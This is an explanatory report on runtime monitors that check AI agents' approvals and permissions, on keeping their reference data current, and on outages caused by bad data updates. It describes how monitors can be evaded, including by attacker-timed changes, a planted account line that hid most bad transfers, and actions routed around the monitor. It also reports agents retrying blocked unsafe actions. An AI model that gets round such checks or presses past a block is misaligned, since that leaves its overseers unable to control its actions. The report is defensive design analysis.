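When a person has to approve an action, the gap between the check and the action can grow from milliseconds to days. Suppose another agent spends a team's last credit while a manager is reviewing a transfer of that credit. Checking again after the manager approves will prevent overspending, but the manager will have approved the transfer for nothing.

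Peng and Wu tested four ways of handling the wait for approval. One transfer in ten needed an approval that took one second, and other transfers competed for the same budgets.

| While the approval is pending | Approvals that became unusable | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait, 8 teams | Same, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lock nothing and check again afterwards | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
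| Lock only the affected budget | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the money | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The 100% failure rate comes from a test built around competing transfers, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The low figures for 64 teams are partly due to the overhead of a research prototype.

Reserving the money works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. The amount leaves the available budget when the review starts and returns if the manager refuses. This suits things that software can count, such as money, stock or seats. It is less useful for facts such as whether a supplier is still under contract. Locking the supplier's record during a long review could even do harm by delaying the entry that cancels the contract until after the payment.

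### Tying an approval to the facts behind it

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment.

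Their design separates the approval, which is a record of somebody's decision, from the "allowance", which is current permission to act on it. A controller manages the allowance in three steps:

1. When it grants an allowance, it stores every input behind the decision, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the policy.
2. Every later event goes into a permanent log. If an event changes one of the stored inputs, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again.
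3. Immediately before paying, the payment software asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. No new event can enter the log between this check and the release of the payment.

A cancelled allowance stays cancelled even if the estimate later returns to $4,800, because the log still contains the change.

Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the latest amount with the limit at payment time would have been enough for this claim. Their commercial-property example makes a better case for storing the inputs. A senior underwriter approves an insurance policy after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and then an inspector reports a fourth. The file still contains a valid senior approval, so a monitor that checks only for that approval would let the agent issue the policy. A controller that had stored the three exceptions would cancel the allowance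 when the fourth was reported.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. In 15 of them, an approval later became invalid. The controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions. It compensated for the other afterwards, because the facts had changed after the controller released the action but before an outside system completed it.

The system they used for comparison identified none of the 15, but they had designed it to check each proposal only once. They did not test a stronger system that applied current policy at payment time, which could have caught many of the same changes. The replay is evidence that the design works as specified, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Two of the four authors have email addresses at RunCtrl, apparently a company in this field, so they may have a commercial interest in the design.

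### Which changes should cancel a permission?

A controller that cancels permissions after every change will block many harmless actions. Bhadane and colleagues ran five cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. Cancelling after any change produced 74 repeat decisions and five needless cancellations, while cancelling only after relevant changes produced neither.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied the same trade-off in 16 kinds of database operation. In one, an agent is about to put a validated dataset into service when somebody adds an audit note to the dataset's record, or the dataset fails a new validation. Either change gives the record a new version number. A version check compares these numbers, so it blocks the agent in both cases. A condition check tests only the facts that make the action safe, so it blocks the agent only after the failed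 validation.

The table shows what happened when the researchers forced a change in the gap just before the action. They also tested five hazards that the conditions did not include, such as an expired approval.

| Check | Unsafe actions, as a share of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unlisted hazards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | Not reported |
| Separate check, then action | 45.5% | 0% | Not reported |
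| Version check in the same step as the action | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Condition check in the same step as the action | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

A separate check just before the action was no better than no check when every change arrived after it. With changes arriving at random times, it let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions, compared with 66% for no check in one of the busiest settings. A late check therefore protects well against accidents, but an attacker who can choose when to make the change can get around it.

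The condition check is the best option if someone has listed every relevant condition. If they haven't, the version check is the better of the two joined checks. It caught three of the unlisted hazards because any change in the record triggers it, but it missed two that were recorded elsewhere, including a new job that had started to use a file the agent was about to delete.

The monitor should also itself record which version the agent read. When the researchers relied on the version number in the agent's request instead, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe action, compared with none when the monitor kept the number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its requests, and a wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version.

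### Permissions that expire

Some changes never reach the monitor, so designers often give permissions a time limit as well. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a rule that lets an agent export data only if somebody has consented in the previous 24 hours. They wrote the violation as:

export(*o*) AND NOT ONCE[0, 24] consent(*o*)

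A violation occurs when the agent exports item *o* and nobody has consented in the last 24 hours to exporting it. In the paper's example, a user consents at hour 0. An export at hour 12 passes, but one at hour 48 is a violation. The user consents again at hour 50, so an export at hour 60 passes.

Kekatos and colleagues had to write this log themselves because the three public collections of agent attacks and risky behaviour they examined contain no timestamps and very few approvals. The example confirms that existing software can check such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would prevent harm.

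A time limit applies whether or not anything has changed. With a 24-hour limit alone, if the user withdraws consent after an hour, exports can continue for another 23 hours. If nothing changes for a year, the user still has to renew consent every day. Suppose 1% of permissions stop being valid each day without any record. Under a 24-hour limit, a permission about to expire has a 1% chance of being out of date. Under a 30-day limit, the chance is 26%, but the user has to renew only a thirtieth as often.

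Some rules count events instead of hours. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that filtering can distort the count. If a rule accepts an approval from the last six events, and software removes routine diagnostic messages before they reach the monitor, an approval more than six events old can still qualify.

### Older versions of the idea

These designs adapt decades-old methods. In optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, a database transaction does its work without locking anything. Just before saving, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has changed, and restarts the transaction if it has. Bhadane and colleagues extend this to business decisions that can take days and depend on policies and approvals as well as stored values.

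*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) sets out usage control, which deals with permissions that can end partway through an action. Traditional access control decides whether to let someone in, and usage control adds duties the user must fulfil, conditions such as the time of day, facts that change as a result of use, and checks that continue for as long as the access lasts. If an agent starts copying 10,000 files and the owner withdraws permission after the first hundred, a check at the start can't stop the rest. A driverless car also needs continuing checks while it follows a path, because a road crew may close the lane, which no software lock can prevent.

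Google's Zanzibar addresses a different problem, in which a check uses an old copy of a permission list. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system stores more than two trillion permission entries for services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube. It keeps copies in over 30 locations, and some copies lag behind the latest changes. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's next request against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text, which Alice didn't want him to see.

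Consulting the newest list for every request would be slow. When Charlie saves the new text, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest list and issues a token that contains the time. The document software stores this token with the new version. When Bob tries to open that version, Zanzibar must use a list at least as recent as the token, which will include his removal. Pang and colleagues report that requests with tokens more than 10 seconds old outnumber the rest by about a hundred to one, so a nearby copy of the list is usually recent enough.

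This guard ensures that the list is recent enough, but it doesn't establish whether an old permission should cover new content. If Alice had never removed Bob, he could read Charlie's text under a permission she gave years ago. People usually want this for a shared document, but not for a script that someone has rewritten since the user approved it. An agent's monitor therefore also has to check the content.

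### What a last-moment check can miss

In the insurance example, suppose the revised estimate is still in an adjuster's inbox when the payment is due. The log contains only the $4,800 figure, so the controller treats the allowance as current and releases the payment. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the controller never releases a payment under a cancelled allowance, but their proof assumes that every relevant event reaches the log first. A third check of the same log would not help, because it would find the same $4,800 figure.

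The records can also be false. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged bank transfers to any account that had not appeared in earlier account data. They then planted one line, formatted like a genuine entry, that named the attacker's account. The rule then missed 94% of the 403 transfers it had caught before. When they changed the rule to trust only accounts returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the planted line never worked. An attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookups could still succeed.

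Some actions may bypass the monitor. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents unsafe effects if every effect passes through it, the check and the effect happen as one step, the monitor rejects every unsafe action, and it fails closed, which means it blocks the action when it can't complete the check. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) likewise assumes that every input and effect passes through trusted software. This assumption fails if an employee edits the database by hand or if a second payment system isn't connected to the monitor. Designers can reduce the risk by giving the necessary passwords and keys only to the monitored software, so the agent has no other way to act.

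Outside services create another gap, because a company can't lock a bank's records while it checks its own. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup where one service confirmed the agent's authority and another system then carried out the action. When they forced changes between these steps, 9.1% of all decisions ended in an unsafe action. The gap closes if the system that carries out the action also checks the approval in the same transaction, as in Santos-Grueiro's test of publishing code.

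Many outside services offer no such transaction. For these, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money first, sending the payment with a unique identifier so that a retry can't cause a second payment, and settling the reservation once the result is known. They have not built or tested this. If the facts change after the payment is sent, the company has to recover the money, and it may be impossible to undo sending an email or deleting a backup.

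### The cost in human attention

Cancelling more permissions creates more work for the people who grant them. In Bhadane and colleagues' replay, the number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43. At those rates, 1,000 actions a day would require 326 reviews instead of 116. If each review took two minutes, that would be about 11 hours of work instead of four. Ordinary work would probably need fewer reviews, because most of the 42 cases contained a deliberate failure.

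*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, though the paper is conceptual and does not measure the effect. A careless renewal can be worse than an expired permission, because it makes a bad approval look current.

Agents can add to the load by retrying after a block. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models, in cases where every retry was unsafe. The agents retried 48.2% of the time when the monitor reported only that the version had changed and showed them an old copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when it reported the failed condition and the current value.

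A controller can also reduce the number of reviews by asking a person only when a decision takes judgement. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' cases, the controller held an action even though the changed amount stayed within the same approval limit. Software could have settled that case by applying the rule to the new amount. The fourth exception on the property does need the underwriter, because deciding whether to accept it takes judgement.

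## How should reference data be refreshed, and what can go wrong with an update?

A last-moment check depends on accurate records, so somebody has to keep them current. Frequent updates shorten the time a monitor uses outdated data. But any update can contain an error, and if a system sends new data to every machine within seconds, the error reaches them all just as quickly.

### How often is often enough?

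Suppose a fact changes at random, at an average rate *r*, and someone refreshes the record of it every *T*. The chance that the fact is still unchanged at time *t* after a refresh is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the probability that the record is current at a random moment:

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*)

For a route, *r* is the sum of the rates for its parts. For example, Lambert and Hays put the chance of a change in Pittsburgh at 0.0068 per map tile in five months. A 9-kilometre route through 300 tiles there would have, on average, 300 × 0.0068 = 2.04 changes in that time. If the mapping team refreshes the map every five months, *rT* is 2.04 and, by the formula, the map of the route is completely right 43% of the time, even though more than 99% of its tiles are right at any moment.

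The table shows the effect of refreshing more often. Its last column applies the formula to an entry that marks a lane as closed, assuming closures last eight hours on average (an invented figure) and can end at any time.

| Refresh every | Whole route current, on average | Whole route current, just before the next refresh | Closure entry still true, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months | 43% | 13% | 0.2% |
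| Month | 82% | 66% | 1% |
| Week | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Day | 99% | 99% | 32% |
| Hour | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

A daily refresh is often enough for lane lines and crosswalks, but it leaves most closure entries wrong. It also misses every closure that began after the refresh, and the last column doesn't include those.

Adding up the rates assumes that tiles change independently, but a road crew often repaints several adjoining tiles at once. If every project changed five of the route's tiles together, the route would have a fifth as many separate changes, and the five-month figure would rise from 43% to 82%. Palo Alto's rate is about a tenth of Pittsburgh's, which gives a five-month figure of 90%.

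The formula also assumes that new data is up to date when it arrives. If surveyors and editors take two weeks to turn a drive into a published map, a car that downloads the map every day has current map data for its route only 82% of the time. That is no better than a monthly refresh with no delay, so the team should shorten that delay before adding more downloads.

### Ways to keep data current

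A fixed schedule is only one way to correct a record, and each method misses something different.

| Method | What prompts a correction | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | The calendar | The record stays wrong until the next refresh |
| Pushed change | The data's owner sends out the change | The owner forgets, or the monitor misses the message |
| Expiry date | The clock | The record goes wrong before it expires, or expires while it is still right |
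| Revocation list | The owner lists the entry as cancelled | The monitor has an old copy of the list, or can't fetch it |
| Fleet report | A car's sensors disagree with the map | No car has passed yet, or the report is a false alarm |

If a monitor receives data only when something changes, silence could mean that nothing has changed or that the connection has broken. Designers can make gaps noticeable by numbering the messages and regularly sending a "no change" message. A monitor that requests the data itself avoids this ambiguity but creates more traffic. Colorado's transportation department describes this problem in the Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025). Users of its roadworks data have to request the feed repeatedly and check whether anything has changed. To learn of changes sooner, they have to send requests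 more often, which puts more load on the computers at both ends. The department wants the national standard to let users request only recent changes and to let agencies push changes out.

Fleet reports are the only method in the table that doesn't depend on the owner or a surveyor noticing the change. Their accuracy varies from car to car, so some researchers have designed schemes for choosing which cars to recruit and reward. Wijaya and colleagues describe schemes based on factors such as the cars' routes, their cost and how much the mapmaker can trust them.

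These methods work best together. A push delivers most changes quickly, an expiry date limits the damage when a push fails, and a scheduled refresh corrects errors that nobody reported.

### When the monitor can't reach the list

A monitor that fails open allows actions when it can't complete its check, and one that fails closed blocks them. Makers of web browsers have faced this choice for decades. Before a browser sends a password to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed record that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. The certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it early, for example because a thief has stolen the key. To find out whether this has happened, the browser can download the authority's list of revoked certificates or ask the authority's server about that one certificate.

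Sometimes the server that handles revocation checks doesn't answer. If browsers refused to connect when this happened, a fault at one certificate authority would cut people off from every site that uses its certificates, so browsers have mostly connected anyway. This is reasonable if the server is merely down. But a thief who can intercept someone's connection and use a stolen key can usually block the revocation check too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

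The industry has responded partly by making certificates expire sooner. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, offers certificates that last about six days. If a thief steals a certificate's key at a random point in its life and every revocation check fails, the thief can keep using it for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days under the old limit, about 24 under the 2029 limit and about three for a six-day certificate.

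A browser can check an expiry date without a connection, because it needs only a roughly correct clock. But sites have to renew more than eight times as often under the 2029 limit as under the old one, and if a site misses a renewal, its visitors see a security warning instead of its home page.

AI agents' permissions could work the same way. If a permission lasts an hour and the monitor loses contact with the owner's records, the agent can carry on until the permission expires (the monitor fails open) and then has to stop (it fails closed). An hour is far too long for a permission to delete backups, though, so the most dangerous actions should need a live check of the owner's records every time.

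### What a road-closure feed contains

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for US road agencies to publish data on roadworks, including where they are, when they start and end, and which lanes they affect. Adoption is voluntary. Version 4.0, released in December 2021, added support for data from connected roadside devices, road restrictions unrelated to roadworks, and more detail on whether workers are present, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*.

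*Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (U.S. DOT Volpe Center, 2026) reports that the national registry listed 40 active feeds in June 2026. The centre, which runs the registry for the US Department of Transportation, had added 10 new or updated feeds since July 2025. Some states are moving to a successor standard, Connected Work Zones, which Colorado was the first to adopt.

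A state's roadworks feed can have large gaps. Wisconsin's feed omits roadworks on local roads, according to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2025). A driverless car that treated every unlisted road there as open could therefore miss local roadworks.

The U.S. DOT Volpe Center monitors the feeds for systemic errors and departures from the standard. This monitoring catches a feed that has stopped working or has the wrong format, but a correctly formatted feed can still list a closure that no crew has set up.

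### A planned closure and one in place

Suppose a feed lists a lane closure from 9 pm to 5 am, but the crew puts out its cones at 8:40 pm, finishes early and reopens the lane at 3 am. A monitor that relies on the feed would wrongly permit driving in the lane from 8:40 to 9 pm and wrongly block it from 3 to 5 am.

Road agencies have known about this gap for years. Iowa State University (2020) found that most states collected their data by hand, through forms or closure-planning systems. These methods recorded plans well but did poorly at recording what was actually on the road. Iowa State University (2021) listed the actual start and stop times of lane closures among the four main gaps in the data.

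The more recent ITE survey suggests that the gap remains. Colorado has about 150 work zones at any time, and most of its feed comes from planned events that control-centre staff record. Contractors are supposed to tell the staff about changes. Only a limited number of sites have connected arrow boards (the flashing signs that direct traffic out of a lane), which report their position and whether they are on. The feed keeps listing a closure for as long as its board is on. Colorado has no good way to link a device to a particular closure, so its software infers the link from place and time, and a wrong inference would be a case of misapplied data.

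California's agency, Caltrans, said in the same survey that its feed updates within one to two minutes "after a change is made to the work zone information". That measures only the delay from the database to the feed. If a crew starts early and the contractor tells nobody, the feed can be hours out of date even though it matches the database. Caltrans enters about 50,000 closure requests a month. If one in a hundred went ahead at a different time from the one on record, 500 entries a month would be wrong.

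Florida asks contractors to mark each closure in its system when they set it up and again when they remove it. This records the real times if they remember to do it. Virginia's staff have to enter the same data in two systems, according to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Improving the Quality and Useability of Planned and Active Work Zone Data*, a project that runs until February 2028.

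Connected devices make updates less dependent on people's memory. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) explains that these devices show whether, when and exactly where a work zone is operating. In Californian tests, connected barrels reported their positions to within 50 centimetres, according to Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026). A freeway lane is more than three metres wide, so this is usually accurate enough to tell which lane is closed.

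Traffic data can also reveal a closure. Iowa State University's *Improving Work Zone Management and Safety through AI-Powered Connected Vehicle Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system that uses position and speed data from connected cars instead of contractors' logs. For each stretch of road, it compares the cars' speed and sideways position with those from a normal week. If a lane closes, the cars shift sideways. The method needs no action from the road crew, but it can't detect a closure until enough connected cars have passed. The published examples compare whole weeks, so they are better evidence about long closures than overnight ones.

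### How accurate are the feeds?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often WZDx entries match conditions on the road. Colorado and California describe their checks to ITE but give no error rates. In the most relevant evaluation, which is still under way, Caltrans plans to compare how human drivers and automated vehicles behave around work zones before and after they receive standardized data. Toyota is preparing to use the data in test vehicles. The project ends in April 2027.

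Until someone measures how reliable closure feeds are, a driverless car should use them mainly as a reason for caution. If a feed lists a closure, the car loses little by taking another route, even if the crew has gone home. A missing entry is very weak evidence that the lane is open. Whatever records Waymo now uses to avoid pre-planned closures probably have the same limits, so its cars still need to recognize cones.

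### Google's blank fields

The discussion so far has treated new data as better than old data. In three large computer outages, the new data was the fault.

Google's Service Control is a runtime monitor for cloud software. It checks that each request from a customer's program has authorization and is within the customer's quota, using policies from a stored database. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for some extra quota checks. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's full incident report, sets out what followed:

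1. Google released the code one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release, so no region showed a problem.
2. On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds.
3. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, restarted and crashed again, in every region.
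4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check, and within 40 minutes they had finished applying it everywhere.
5. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. One region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

Google (2025) reported that the outage lasted three hours and affected services including Gmail, Google Drive and dozens of cloud products. Programs that depended on the monitor could not get a verdict, so it failed closed, although no one had chosen that behavior.

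Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it still serves requests when one of its checks fails. Failing open is sensible for quota checks, because a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little harm. It would be a poor choice for authorization checks, because it could let an intruder read someone's files. Google did not say in its report whether the promise covers both kinds of check.

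The same outage took down the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, which delayed its first notice by about an hour. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and offers to block bots. Its machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits, or "features", the model considers. A database query rebuilds the file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

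According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed a database's permissions on 18 November 2025, and the query used to build a feature file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software failed.

The engineers were updating the database gradually, so for a while the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used. The network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the team at first suspected an attack. The team took about three hours to identify the file, stop new versions and restore an old one.

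Different products failed in different ways:

- Sites on Cloudflare's newer software returned error pages.
- On the older software, every request got a bot score of zero and no error appeared. Sites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors.
- Cloudflare's login service rejected most new logins but left existing sessions alone, so it failed closed for newcomers only.
- The email filter lost one source of data and carried on with less accurate spam detection, so it failed partly open.

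The older software's behaviour is more worrying for a safety monitor because a score of zero looks like an ordinary verdict, whereas anyone who sees an error page knows that something is wrong. A site's owner might blame the zero scores on a surge of bots.

### CrowdStrike's extra field

CrowdStrike's security software watches for attacks on Windows computers, using detection rules that the company sends out separately. On 19 July 2024, a new rule made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. The software read past the end of its data and crashed the computer, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains.

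CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release also expected 21 inputs, because the definition it relied on specified 21, so it approved the rule. Earlier tests and releases hadn't revealed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it.

CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again. Restoring an old file is quick only if the machine can still receive it, and many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to repair them by hand, which is partly why recovery took far longer than Google's.

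### Catching a bad update

All three companies treated the data as less dangerous than the software that reads it. Google and CrowdStrike tested new software carefully but let new data reach every machine at once. The same data can be harmless to one version of a program and crash another, so data has to be tested with each version that will read it.

Simple validation would have caught the error in each of these updates. A program can reject a policy with blank fields, a file with more than 200 features, or a rule that uses more inputs than the software supplies. The program has to take these limits from the software that will read the data. CrowdStrike's checker took them from the same wrong definition as the rule, so it missed the error. Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from customers.

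When new data fails validation, the monitor can keep using the last good version. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and adopted it in 2026 as the first choice for its network. If no old version is available, the system fails open or closed. Bot detection fails open.

Old data is a good substitute only while it stays roughly accurate. On the Pittsburgh route, each extra day with an old map adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance that something has changed. A closure entry can go out of date within hours, so a monitor should store an age limit with each kind of data and stop falling back on data older than that limit.

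Restoring an old version can also restore a permission that someone has cancelled. Suppose version 42 of an agent's allowlist removes a supplier but contains a formatting error that crashes the monitor. Going back to version 41 fixes the crash but also lets the agent pay the supplier again. Designers can avoid this by keeping cancellations in a separate list that a rollback doesn't change. That list could itself disappear, as the separately stored speed restrictions did on the Cambrian line, so the monitor should not start without it.

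### Releasing data in stages

Validation can't catch every fault, so companies also send an update to a few machines first. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and gave customers control over when and where they receive them. Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration data gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare believes it would now catch a repeat of the November fault before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

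Staged release works well for faults that are frequent and obvious. Suppose a company sends new map data to 40 of its 4,000 cars. If the data crashes the software within a minute, the company will know almost immediately. But if it causes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours of driving, each of the 40 cars must drive for about 75 hours before there is a 95% chance that the error has occurred at least once.

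Vehicles may encounter an error in the updated data and still not report it. If an update deletes a road edge beside a utility pole, the file is still valid, the software runs normally, and the monitor raises fewer alarms than before. A company that looks only at crashes and error rates would conclude that the update was a success.

The company can find such errors by running the monitor on the same recorded driving with the old data and the new, and listing every verdict that differs. A person then reviews the actions that the monitor used to block and now allows. An unexpectedly large number of differences may also point to an error, because an update meant to reopen one lane should not change verdicts across a whole city.

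Changes to the release process can themselves cause outages. On 20 February 2026, a Cloudflare service failed because of new code for removing customers' internet address ranges. The code was meant to replace a risky manual step, as part of the same programme that introduced staged releases (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Urgent updates and careful ones

Testing an update for 75 hours is useless if the update records a lane closure that lasts eight hours. Security companies have the same problem, because a new attack can spread while they are still testing a rule that would stop it. Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike all had good reasons to build ways to send out data quickly.

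Since the outages, all three companies have accepted some delay in their updates. Google promises in its report, which Ventrata reproduces, to spread data gradually even where the business wants it everywhere at once. After another outage in December 2025, Cloudflare's technology chief wrote that data for "rapid threat response" needs the same safeguards as software, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

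A careful process can still handle many updates. In one week of 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 staged releases of one system, often with several under way at once. But frequent releases don't make each one arrive sooner, so a car approaching a new closure may not get the update it needs in time.

Urgent facts are better sent through a separate, tightly limited channel. A closure message might contain only a stretch of road, a lane and an expiry time, in a format that the cars' software has handled thousands of times. It could close a lane but never open one, and if it closed more than a few kilometres, the system could hold it for human review. A mistake would then cause some detours for a few hours. New formats, new kinds of rule and anything that removes a restriction would go through the slower process.

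This division isn't perfectly safe, because a restriction can also do harm. CrowdStrike's rule was meant only to detect attacks, but it disabled the computers it was protecting. The limits on size and format matter as much as the rule that urgent messages may only restrict. Waymo's same-day map changes after the San Antonio flood were a similar urgent restriction.

Recovery needs planning as well, because monitors that all request new data at once can overload the source, as Google's servers did when they restarted. Google promised to add random, lengthening delays between attempts, according to Ventrata's copy of its report. Expiry times need to be spread out too, because if 10,000 agents' permissions all expire at midnight, the owner's server will face 10,000 renewals at once, and any agent that can't get through will stop work.
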